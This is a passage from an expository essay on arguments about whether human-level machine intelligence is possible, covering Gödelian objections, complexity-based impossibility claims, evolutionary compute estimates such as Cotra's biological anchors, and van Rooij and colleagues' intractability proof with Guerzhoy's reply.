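The most direct way to reject premise 2 is to argue that human minds do something no program can do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued this in 1961 using Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system has statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument further. His 1994 version is about programs that never stop and resembles the proof that no program can solve the halting problem.

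Suppose that a program A can establish everything that mathematicians can establish about which programs run forever. When A receives the text of a program P, it stops only if it has established that P would run forever on its own text. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that it never makes a mistake. Now suppose that A receives its own text. If A stopped, it would have wrongly concluded that it runs forever on that text. A is sound, so it does not stop. We now know that A runs forever on its own text, but A can't establish this, because it would have to stop to do so. Mathematicians can therefore establish something that A cannot, which contradicts the first assumption.

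The weak point is the assumption that we can know A is sound. We have shown only that *if* A is sound, then A runs forever on its own text, and a program can prove that conditional too. Putnam raised this objection to an early form of the argument in 1960. A program that matched human mathematicians might be far too long and complicated for anyone to check, or it might make occasional mistakes, as mathematicians do. Penrose considered both possibilities and found them implausible, because he thinks mathematicians ultimately rely on principles they can see to be true. That may be so for the axioms in a textbook, but it's much harder to believe about everything in a brain that leads a mathematician to a theorem.

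Turing had discussed a similar objection in 1950. He pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the limits that apply to machines, and that people often give wrong answers too. He added that even if a person outwits one machine, another might be cleverer.

Even if Penrose is right, intelligence remains physically possible to build. He attributes mathematical insight to quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm reproduces. Since a digital computer can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, though slowly, he has to assume physics that nobody has yet discovered. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could use the same processes. Hubert Dreyfus denied in 1972 that the brain follows symbolic rules, and Chalmers similarly replies that an artificial system need not follow such rules either.

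### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they think that no one can turn those laws into a working program. Their argument, slightly condensed, is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. This requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour.
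3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the human neurocognitive system is complex.
4. So AGI is impossible.

They mean it is mathematically impossible, like an algorithm for the halting problem, not just beyond present technology. In the terms of the first section, they claim an algorithmic limit. They make the same claim about the general intelligence of crows.

The case for their third premise is strongest for methods that learn from samples. In a complex system, what happens next can depend on a long history, and averages over time or many cases discard important information. Past samples may then be a poor guide to new situations, and small errors in a model grow exponentially. Turbulent flow is one of the simplest examples. Conversation is a harder case because it depends on the speakers' shared knowledge and on intentions they form as they talk.

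Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". It can mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully (the epistemic sense) or that no method could ever exist (the logical sense). Solving the halting problem is logically impossible because a solution would lead to a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction. They survey existing methods and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say concluded that the necessary advance in mathematics would never come. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus. He also quotes the complex systems textbook that Landgrebe and Smith rely on, which describes these systems as algorithmic.

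His other reply, that an intelligent machine doesn't need a full model, seems more important because it would apply even if such a model were impossible. Every model leaves things out, including a human driver's picture of the world, and human drivers have accidents. There is also no standard brain to copy, and a machine only has to perform somewhere within the range of human ability.

Turing's example of the differential analyser supports this reply. A weather simulation also departs from the real weather within a few weeks but goes on producing realistic storms. If a woman and her emulation gave different but sensible answers, the emulation would have failed to predict hers but succeeded as an intelligent system. Small errors could still build up until the emulation stopped making sense. Whether they would depends on how brains work, and a general theorem about complex systems is unlikely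 to settle it.

ChatGPT has cast doubt on one of the book's more specific claims. Landgrebe and Smith held that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Within a year, Rapaport observed that ChatGPT arguably did this, although he denied that it understood what it produced. ChatGPT also does not emulate a brain, so its success weakens the premise that emulation is the only route, at least for conversation.

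### Organisms and affordances

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that algorithms lack an ability that every organism has. They build on the psychologist James Gibson's concept of an affordance. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains affordances as opportunities to engage with things in ways that reflect the perceiver's abilities and purposes. A screwdriver, for instance, can also open a tin of paint, prop open a window or serve as a child's drumstick.

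Roli and colleagues claim that nobody can list all such uses in advance or deduce them from a description of the screwdriver, because they depend on who picks it up, what that person wants and what else is nearby. They argue that an algorithm works within a set of possibilities fixed by its designers, whereas an organism has to keep itself alive, so it has its own goals and can take up possibilities nobody listed. Jaeger later extended the argument in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), where he argues that artificial "agents" are not, and never will be, proper agents.

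But a program can find a use for something without a list of uses. A robot arm's fixed set of motor commands can be combined into an immense number of movements, and the robot can learn by trial what each one achieves. The Avida populations likewise evolved programs for EQU that no one had written, using a fixed set of instructions. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) treats affordances as something a robot must learn for itself, with techniques that overlap with those for learning a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of actions. The paper describes a research programme and does not establish that robots can match animals.

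The point about goals is harder to answer, because the researchers behind Avida chose what to reward, and a robot's designers usually do the same. But the existence argument suggests an answer. If premise 2 is true, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a hungry animal would look for food in its simulated surroundings, and would try new ways to get it as often as the real animal does. Roli and colleagues could deny that the simulation was a real agent, but that would be a dispute about the word "agent", not about behaviour. Or they could deny that a computer can reproduce what goes on inside an organism. The impossibility of listing affordances does not establish that, because nobody can list in advance all the programs that people will write either, and every one of them will run on a computer.

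### 750 megabytes

People sometimes cite the human genome as evidence that the design of an intelligent system need not be very large. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so takes 2 bits to record, which makes the total about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is about three times the capacity that Turing gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

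This seems to limit the size of the initial design, because the genome is most of what a child inherits, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. An adult brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections among 86 billion neurons. It takes about 36 bits to specify one of these neurons, so a list of where each connection goes would be about 600,000 times as long as the genome. The genome must instead contain something closer to rules for growing a brain that can learn.

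Turing proposed to build machines in a similar way. He estimated that sixty programmers might write a program for the imitation game in fifty years, if none of their work went to waste, and he wanted a quicker method. He suggested programming a "child machine" and educating it. He compared the structure of this machine to hereditary material, and hoped that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

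The bound is less secure because it leaves out the cell that reads the genome. A genome does nothing without an egg cell, which already contains the machinery to copy DNA and turn genes into proteins. As with Solomonoff's predictor, the length of a description depends on the machine that reads it. Proteins also fold according to the laws of physics, without any instructions. A computer given the 750 megabytes would need another program to do the work of the cell and its chemistry, and nobody knows how long that program would be. A program that simulated atoms might be fairly short, but it would be as slow as the atom-by-atom simulation of a brain.

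The genome also leaves out what a person learns from experience, and by the age of twenty she has been awake for more than 100,000 hours. The bound therefore applies at most to what engineers would have to design, not to what the finished system would have to contain. Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating a child machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

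A short design can also be very hard to find. There are about 10 to the power of 1.8 billion different strings of 6 billion bits, and knowing the size of the genome does not help identify which of them would work. The estimate gives engineers some reason to think that the program would not be impossibly long, but it does not give them a way to begin writing it.

### Human level and no further

The existence argument supports only human-level machine intelligence, because its example is the human brain. Chalmers notes that, beyond a certain point, making a brain emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. An emulation on faster hardware could think faster, and researchers might learn from it how to make improvements, but he needs separate arguments for intelligence above the human level.

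The argument does not support the idea of a universal learner, and premise 2 counts against it. If a computer can reproduce the workings of a brain, then the brain's predictions are computable. By Putnam's argument, there is then a computable sequence that the person would never learn to predict, however long they lived. Anyone who believes that people can learn every computable pattern must therefore give up premise 2 and this argument for human-level intelligence on a digital computer.

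## The argument from evolution and what repeating it would cost

Chalmers expects engineers to succeed in building an intelligent machine because evolution produced intelligent brains without foresight, although the existence of brains does not help engineers find a design. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same kind of argument since the 1970s. He compared it with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people built aircraft.

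Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two forms of this reasoning. The argument from problem difficulty runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. So human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. So engineers will probably produce it before long.

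The argument from evolutionary algorithms has the same first two steps but requires less ingenuity from engineers, who would only have to simulate natural selection on computers fast enough to repeat what evolution did.

Step 3 needs support from elsewhere. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things people achieved but evolution did not. But anyone confident enough in engineers would expect them to solve even problems too hard for evolution, in which case the history of life adds nothing to the argument. Most of the dispute is about step 2.

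### Two universes

Suppose there are two possible universes, each with 10²² planets that have life. In the first, human-level intelligence evolves on 1 such planet in 10, so there are 10²¹ civilisations. In the second, it evolves on 1 in 10²⁰, so there are only 100. Every civilisation in either universe finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, so this finding can't help its members work out which universe they live in. This is an observation selection effect, like the one in Guerzhoy's argument. Shulman and Bostrom's example of a hard case is more extreme, at 1 planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

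A civilisation could easily have arisen on a planet without bats or dolphins, so their presence on Earth is some evidence that sonar is not very hard to evolve. The same inference is not sound for intelligence, even though an engineer might think the two equally difficult.

The objection assumes a large universe. If only 10¹⁰ planets had life, and each had a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of evolving intelligence, almost certainly none would evolve it. In a universe that small, our existence would be strong evidence that intelligence is more common than that.

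### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules for handling such evidence. According to the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should treat yourself as a random draw from everyone in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

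In their example, a fair coin toss determines how many people God creates. Heads means ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, and tails means a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know these rules, and later you learn that your room is one of the first ten.

| | SSA | SSA and SIA together |
|---|---|---|
| Before you learn your room number | Heads and tails equally likely | Tails 100 times as likely |
| After you learn it | Heads 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

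If you start out thinking the two universes above are equally likely, they stay equally likely under SSA, because all intelligent beings in both universes come from planets where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, the first universe becomes 10¹⁹ times as likely as the second, because it has 10¹⁹ times as many civilisations. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured the second universe by a trillion to one, the first would still be ten million times as likely under SIA.

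So SIA almost guarantees step 2, nearly regardless of what anyone discovers about biology. It also implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will find such conclusions objectionable.

However, SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because it counts only observers in our situation, who live on a planet about 4.5 billion years old and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, few civilisations would be in that position. SIA therefore allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

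Philosophers have not settled which rule is right. Anyone who rejects SIA has to look for evidence that could not have come from a selection effect.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

A civilisation's own ancestors must have taken every step that intelligence requires, however improbable. Nothing guarantees that clever animals will also appear on other branches of the tree of life, so their presence is evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, even under the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

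The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they remember well, communicate visually and use tools. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split off about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number.

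Suppose we think it equally likely that animals like these appear on 1 per cent of the planets with civilisations or on all of them. Under SSA, finding them on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. This is good evidence that no step between the wormlike ancestor and the abilities of a crow was extremely improbable.

It is weaker evidence about what came before and after. As far as anyone knows, nervous systems like ours evolved only once, so they may have needed extraordinary luck. The common ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made intelligence possible later. Eyes, for example, developed separately in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. All these animals also shared one planet, and anything unusually favourable about it would have helped every branch.

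We also don't know that a crow's abilities are a stage on the way to a human's. Shulman and Bostrom compare those abilities to chess programs, which beat people at chess but are hard to adapt to anything else. The fact that no second species has reached human level is only weak evidence that the last step is hard, since the first species to take it may prevent others from following. Humans now occupy the ecological niche that a rival tool-user would need, and all other hominids are extinct.

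### How many hard steps

Part of the evidence from the timing of human evolution also suggests that intelligence does not evolve easily. The Earth will probably remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, so humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through its habitable period. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this would be a strange coincidence if intelligence evolved easily. Nothing in biology connects the average time needed to evolve intelligence with the lifetime of the Sun, so before looking at the evidence we should expect that time to be either much shorter or much longer than a few billion years. If it were much shorter, most civilisations would arise early in their planet's history. Ours did not, so the average time is probably much longer, which would mean that most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

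Carter's conclusion depends on the prior probabilities we assign to different lengths of time. But the same approach limits the number of "hard steps", which would on average take longer than the whole habitable period.

The economist Robin Hanson explained this with locks. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and the expected times range from 0.01 to 100 hours. We hear only from the few who succeed. For them, the hard locks all took about the same time, usually 0.2 or 0.3 hours each, and this would be true even if one had an expected time of a million years. The time left at the end is also about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

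About a fifth of the Earth's habitable period remains, which suggests roughly five hard steps. In the simplest model, a planet that completes the n hard steps it needs within its habitable period has a 0.8ⁿ chance of completing them in the first 80 per cent of that period.

| Hard steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
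| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

This is strong evidence against a history with hundreds of lucky accidents. But it limits the number of hard steps, not how hard they were. A single step with a chance of 1 in 10²⁰ fits the Earth's timing as well as one with a chance of 1 in 100, so the second universe remains possible.

The timing is more informative about recent evolution. Hard steps tend to be hundreds of millions of years apart, and the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred since then. The last step to humans may still have been a hard one, and neither the timing nor the evidence from crows and octopuses limits how improbable it was.

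The model makes the questionable assumptions that each hard step has a constant chance of occurring each year and that a step is permanent once a lineage has taken it, although an asteroid could wipe that lineage out. It also leaves out evolutionary dead ends. For example, nervous systems might evolve easily, but the first kind to appear might fill every niche and usually be unable to develop into a human-level brain. Few planets would then produce intelligence, but those that did would have timing similar to Earth's.

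When a hard step occurred also affects whether it matters to engineers. Shulman notes that engineers don't need to reinvent multicellular life, because they already have computers. If there was no hard step late in the evolution of human intelligence, he adds, a human-level machine might follow a chimpanzee-level one with little warning.

A later forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, proposes a hard step where the evidence leaves room for one. It divides human intelligence into a simple module and a very complex one. On this account, the complex module appeared in a chimpanzee-like ancestor by sheer luck, the sort of fluke that Guerzhoy finds hard to believe. Natural selection then quickly adapted the simple module to work with it. The post conjectures that finding the complex module by search is intractable, so people would have to copy it from the brain.

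The post gives analogies for this conjecture but no proof. One reader replied that a problem can be intractable in general but feasible at the size that matters, and the post's author accepted this. Another thought the hard step could not have come so late, because chimpanzees already have so many human abilities, such as self-awareness and problem solving. The success of language models also seems to count against the conjecture, since nobody copied them from a brain, though they learned from text that humans wrote.

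### Counting the computation

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also requires an estimate of how much computation evolution used. Most published estimates count the computation done by nervous systems, because an engineer evolving intelligent programs would have to run each candidate's brain to see how well it performed.

Shulman and Bostrom start with about 10¹⁹ insects and generously give each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly. They multiply the resulting 10²⁴ neurons by ten to include all other animals, and the simulation has to cover a billion years. The computation needed for each neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 floating-point operations (FLOP) to simulate one second of a neuron's activity, and a realistic model of its electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. More detailed models could need up to 10,000 times as much computation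 as the realistic one, while models that treat groups of neurons together could need a thousandth as much as the simple one.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that could raise the growth rate of the world economy roughly tenfold. One of her six reference points, the evolution anchor, is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time.

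| | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous systems alive at one time | 10²⁵ neurons | 10²¹ worms |
| Computation for each | 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per neuron | 10⁴ FLOP per second per worm |
| Computation for all of them | 10²⁵ to 10³⁵ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP per second |
| Duration | 1 billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds | 600 million years, rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds |
| Total | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

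The totals for Shulman and Bostrom differ from the range in their paper, 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. Their range is the speed, in FLOP per second, of a computer that would simulate the billion years of evolution in one year. Multiplying it by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives the total. The lower end also seems to be a mistake, because their own inputs give about 10³⁴.

After these corrections, the low end is close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement gives little reassurance because both numbers depend on a model of the neuron that needs very little computation. If each of a nematode's roughly 300 neurons needed the realistic electrical model, Cotra's total would rise to about 4 × 10⁴⁵. She writes that she spent less time on this anchor than on any of the others.

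*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, estimates evolution's total computation from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. Converting energy into computation at the efficiency of a human brain gives an upper bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and using the efficiency of the whole body gives 2 × 10⁴⁰. Both are slightly below Cotra's estimate. But the result depends heavily on how much of the energy is counted. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, all the sunlight that has reached the Earth in 600 million years would be enough for about 10⁴⁷ FLOP, so the draft's upper bounds hold only if less than a millionth of that energy is counted.

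### The environment and the failed planets

These estimates leave out the animals' environment. Evolution took place in a physical world that already existed, but a simulation would have to compute the soil, the water, the weather and the animals' bodies.

If engineers spent as much computation on the environment as on the brains, each of Cotra's worms would have 10⁴ FLOP per second for everything around it. That is enough to update a block of 1,000 cells of soil ten times a second, using one operation per cell each time. If each worm's environment instead needed 10¹¹ FLOP per second, less than a hundredth of what a modern graphics card can do, the total would rise to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

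Shulman and Bostrom think such realism is probably unnecessary. Programs already learn in abstract settings such as games and symbolic mathematics, and an environment designed to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. Cotra likewise expects an environment to need much less computation than the agent in it. The Avida experiment gives this view some support, since complex functions evolved there in a very simple world. But nobody knows how simple a world can be and still produce human-level intelligence. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate one, but they would be limited to the speed of real animals, so repeating the important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

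Cotra mentions two more omissions. For animals with very few neurons, simulating the workings of their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Her estimate also leaves out everything before the first neurons.

The selection effect could matter far more than any of these. The estimates cover the history of one planet, on which evolution happened to succeed. If intelligence evolves on only 1 planet in 10²⁰, engineers who repeated the process would need 10²⁰ attempts on average, and the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to 10⁶¹ FLOP.

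### Evolution compared with training runs

The research institute Epoch AI lists the training of xAI's model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 already held this position in September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which also notes that developers often keep such figures secret. Larger runs may well have taken place since.

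Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is 2 × 10¹⁴ times the compute of the Grok 4 run. At her rate of 10²⁵ FLOP per second of evolution, that run corresponds to 50 seconds of the history of life.

Epoch estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that could continue, a run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would be possible about 20 years after Grok 4. At fourfold or sixfold growth, the ends of Epoch's range, it would take 24 or 18 years. Shulman and Bostrom were much more pessimistic. They assumed that computers would become ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and that using more or specialised machines, or running them for longer, would add only a few more factors of ten. Training runs have grown faster partly because companies have spent more on them.

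These dates depend almost entirely on the assumption that growth continues. If growth is fivefold a year, even a ten-million-fold increase in the total, like the one for the worms' surroundings, delays them by only ten years. If the method and the total are fixed, the gap is a hardware limit.

### Why engineers might need less

Natural selection is a wasteful way to produce intelligence, mainly because it is not directed towards it. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it. Where most animals die young, an ability to learn has little time to be useful. Much selection acts on other traits, such as immune defences and parasites' ways of evading them. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and an engineer could avoid all these sources of waste.

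Cotra adds that evolution's populations were probably far larger than necessary, because their size depended on how many animals an environment could feed. Survival was also a very noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can still die through bad luck. An engineer could use smaller populations and clearer tests.

Existing AI systems are more direct evidence of how efficient training is compared with evolution. AlphaStar, a program that Google DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, used about 10²³ FLOP, which is less than one second of evolution by Cotra's estimate. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which resembled tiny jellyfish, but it beat most human players. However, AlphaStar began by imitating human games, and language models learn from human writing, so both started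 with the products of brains that had already evolved. Training may be less efficient for abilities that AI systems can't learn from people.

None of this determines how much engineers would save. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" for all anyone knows. These savings would reduce Cotra's figure to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ FLOP. A run of 10³⁶ FLOP would still be two billion times larger than Grok 4's. The K computer, the world's fastest in 2011, could do 10¹⁶ FLOP in one second. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed, and thought the argument from problem difficulty might be easier to support.

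Cotra did not try to calculate the savings either. She thought there were fairly straightforward ways to improve on evolution, but left the anchor at about 10⁴¹, partly to make up for what she had omitted. She then gave each of her six anchors a probability of being roughly right for the AI methods of 2020. Three of them assume a neural network that does somewhat more computation per second than a human brain, and differ in how long the network must act before it receives feedback on its performance.

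| Reference point | Typical requirement in FLOP | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
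| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

She therefore thought it about 80 per cent likely that less computation than evolution used would be enough. These probabilities are her judgements about how efficient engineers' methods are, not figures derived from the totals. She thought a 25 per cent chance of needing more than evolution used, instead of 10, was defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50.

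## The claimed proof of 2024 that learning human-like intelligence is infeasible

Cotra thought it likely that people could train a transformative AI with less computation than evolution used. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that no feasible amount of computation is enough to learn human-like intelligence from examples of human behaviour. The paper circulated as a preprint from 2023 and came out in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in September 2024.

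Iris van Rooij and her five co-authors assume that human thought is a form of computation, so that some program behaves as people do. They do not object to the argument from brains, but they reject the inference that engineers will soon find such a program, and they quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They also worry that some researchers in their own field, cognitive science, treat chatbots as models of the mind or use them in place of human participants in experiments.

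### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She learns from examples of situations and what people do in them, and can draw as many as she has time for. The examples contain no errors, irrelevant detail or sampling bias. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Real engineers mostly work with text from the internet, and often don't know who produced it or in what circumstances. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is infeasible for Dr. Ingenia, it must be infeasible for real engineers too.

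They call the task AI-by-Learning. Dr. Ingenia has a way to draw samples from a distribution D, which sets the probabilities of situations and behaviours. She also has a limit K on the length of her program, which stands for the memory of her computer. She has to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is a situation drawn from D, written as a string of n bits.
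- A(s) is what the program does in that situation.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might display in situation s.
- |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat chance. It can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

This standard is deliberately very low. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and a person might display 64 of them in any given situation. A random choice is then human-like 6.25 per cent of the time. If situations are 100 bits long and the margin is 1/n², the program needs to reach only 6.26 per cent. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time either, but only with probability at least δ(n). This can shrink in the same way as ε(n), so a method that worked in one attempt out of 100 could be good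 enough.

Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that every program Dr. Ingenia considers runs quickly. Any difficulty then lies in finding the program, so their result would hold even if human thinking needed little computation.

### The proof

The proof has the same form as the one for Linear Chess in the first section, in which a fast method for one problem would also solve another problem that is hard. The hard problem in this case is Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a number k and a source of n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1. The solver can rely on one of two things being true:

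- **Perfect:** some fast program of at most k bits gives the right label every time.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits, fast or slow, gives the right label with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The task is to decide which case holds. If c is 1/2 and the strings are 10,000 bits long, the limit in the second case exceeds one half by only about 10⁻³⁰.

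Labels that a program can predict perfectly may still look random to anybody who lacks that program, like the output of the pseudorandom generators in the section on the 1990s. Somebody with the program could quickly confirm that it worked, but finding it might require a search through all the programs of up to k bits.

Shuichi Hirahara made an advance in 2022 by proving that a problem of this kind is NP-hard. A year earlier, in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, he and Nanashima had described linking the difficulty of learning to NP-hardness as a decades-old challenge.

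Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method, M, for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues show how to use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations, the labels 0 and 1 as the only two behaviours, and k as the limit K.
2. Run M on samples from the source to get a program A.
3. Test A on fresh samples and record how often it gives the right label.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the best score.
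5. If the best score is clearly above 50 per cent, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

For example, suppose M beats chance by one percentage point in one run out of 100. In the "perfect" case, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 4 in 100,000. With a million fresh samples for each test, the typical error in a score is about 0.05 percentage points, so a program that is right 51 per cent of the time is easy to tell from one that guesses. In the "chance" case, no program of the permitted length is noticeably better than a coin toss, so every score is close to 50 per cent. The scores therefore distinguish the two cases, and if M were fast, this would be a fast method for an NP-hard problem.

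This method uses random samples and has a small chance of error. The proof must therefore assume that no fast randomised method solves NP-hard problems either (NP ⊄ BPP). Specialists widely believe this, but it implies P ≠ NP, which *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026) still treated as unproven.

The proof also needs the limit on program length. In the "chance" case, the guarantee covers only programs of up to k bits, so if M could return a longer one, it might beat chance in both cases and the test would no longer tell them apart. The argument therefore does not cover engineers who accept a program longer than the shortest good one. Real engineers usually do, because they care about what a system can do and can often buy more memory.

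### What van Rooij and colleagues infer from it

Because every existing AI system took a feasible amount of time to make, Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that all of them must have failed at AI-by-Learning, however impressive they look. They call these systems "decoys" and expect them to be wrong in exponentially many situations. They think it astronomically unlikely that a system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind.

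They draw the same conclusion about any single broad ability, such as language or reasoning, because each has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building the mind in parts would not help. If making the parts and joining them were both feasible, making the whole would be feasible too, which contradicts the theorem.

They describe a cycle in which an AI system seems human-like until somebody tests it more rigorously, and they expect the cycle to continue. In their view, anyone who finds an AI system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. That makes their prediction hard to refute, since they can always attribute a good result to a poor test.

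Their argument against the claim that AGI is inevitable is partly separate. They hold that anyone who calls it inevitable must prove that a feasible method exists and must also have one. This is a fair demand of someone who claims certainty, but it doesn't apply to someone who only thinks AGI is likely, as Chalmers and Cotra did.

### Whose behaviour do the samples describe?

Michael Guerzhoy, whose classification of sceptical arguments appears in the first section, replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He argues that the proof is about a different problem from the one the original paper's abstract claims to settle. *Computational Brain & Behavior* published a version of his reply in 2026.

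His main objection concerns the first step of the method above, where M receives whatever strings and labels the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies instead of examples of human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia's method could work well on human behaviour but fail on these strings. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction would disappear.

The paper uses the letter D for both kinds of data. In the informal account, D describes what people do in different situations, but in the appendix, M has to learn "regardless of the distribution". If D can be anything, the proof works, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every quickly computable pattern. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known this in broad terms since Valiant's 1984 work on learning. Hirahara and Nanashima likewise describe the standard theory as requiring a learner to succeed on every function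 in a class and on every distribution of examples.

Human behaviour follows a very particular distribution. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and photographs of natural scenes have a regular structure that random pixels lack. Such facts rule out most of the distributions the proof allows.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories. The mathematics doesn't refer to people, so the same proof would imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. But neural networks have done this well since 2012, with accuracy far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories.

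A defender could reply that ImageNet is intractable after all and that the networks were lucky, so Guerzhoy gives the simpler example of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. This is obviously easy, yet the substitution works just as well. Something must therefore be wrong with the claim, with the way van Rooij and colleagues formalised it, or with the proof.

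They do place one restriction on D, which is that a program must be able to draw samples from it quickly. Van Rooij had stressed this in a post on the social network X. But the restriction still allows many behaviours that people never show. For example, a program can quickly produce random strings and label them with a cryptographic function, and a learner without the key could not predict the labels. To apply the theorem to people, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is similarly hard to learn.

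The low standard of success causes another problem for the proof. Suppose that behaviours are typed replies of up to 20 characters from a set of 30. There are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ possible replies, so even if a billion of them were human-like in a given situation, a random reply would be human-like only about 3 times in 10²¹. A one-line program that always types "I don't know" does far better, and so meets the formal standard without learning anything, because a person might well give this reply in at least one situation in a hundred.

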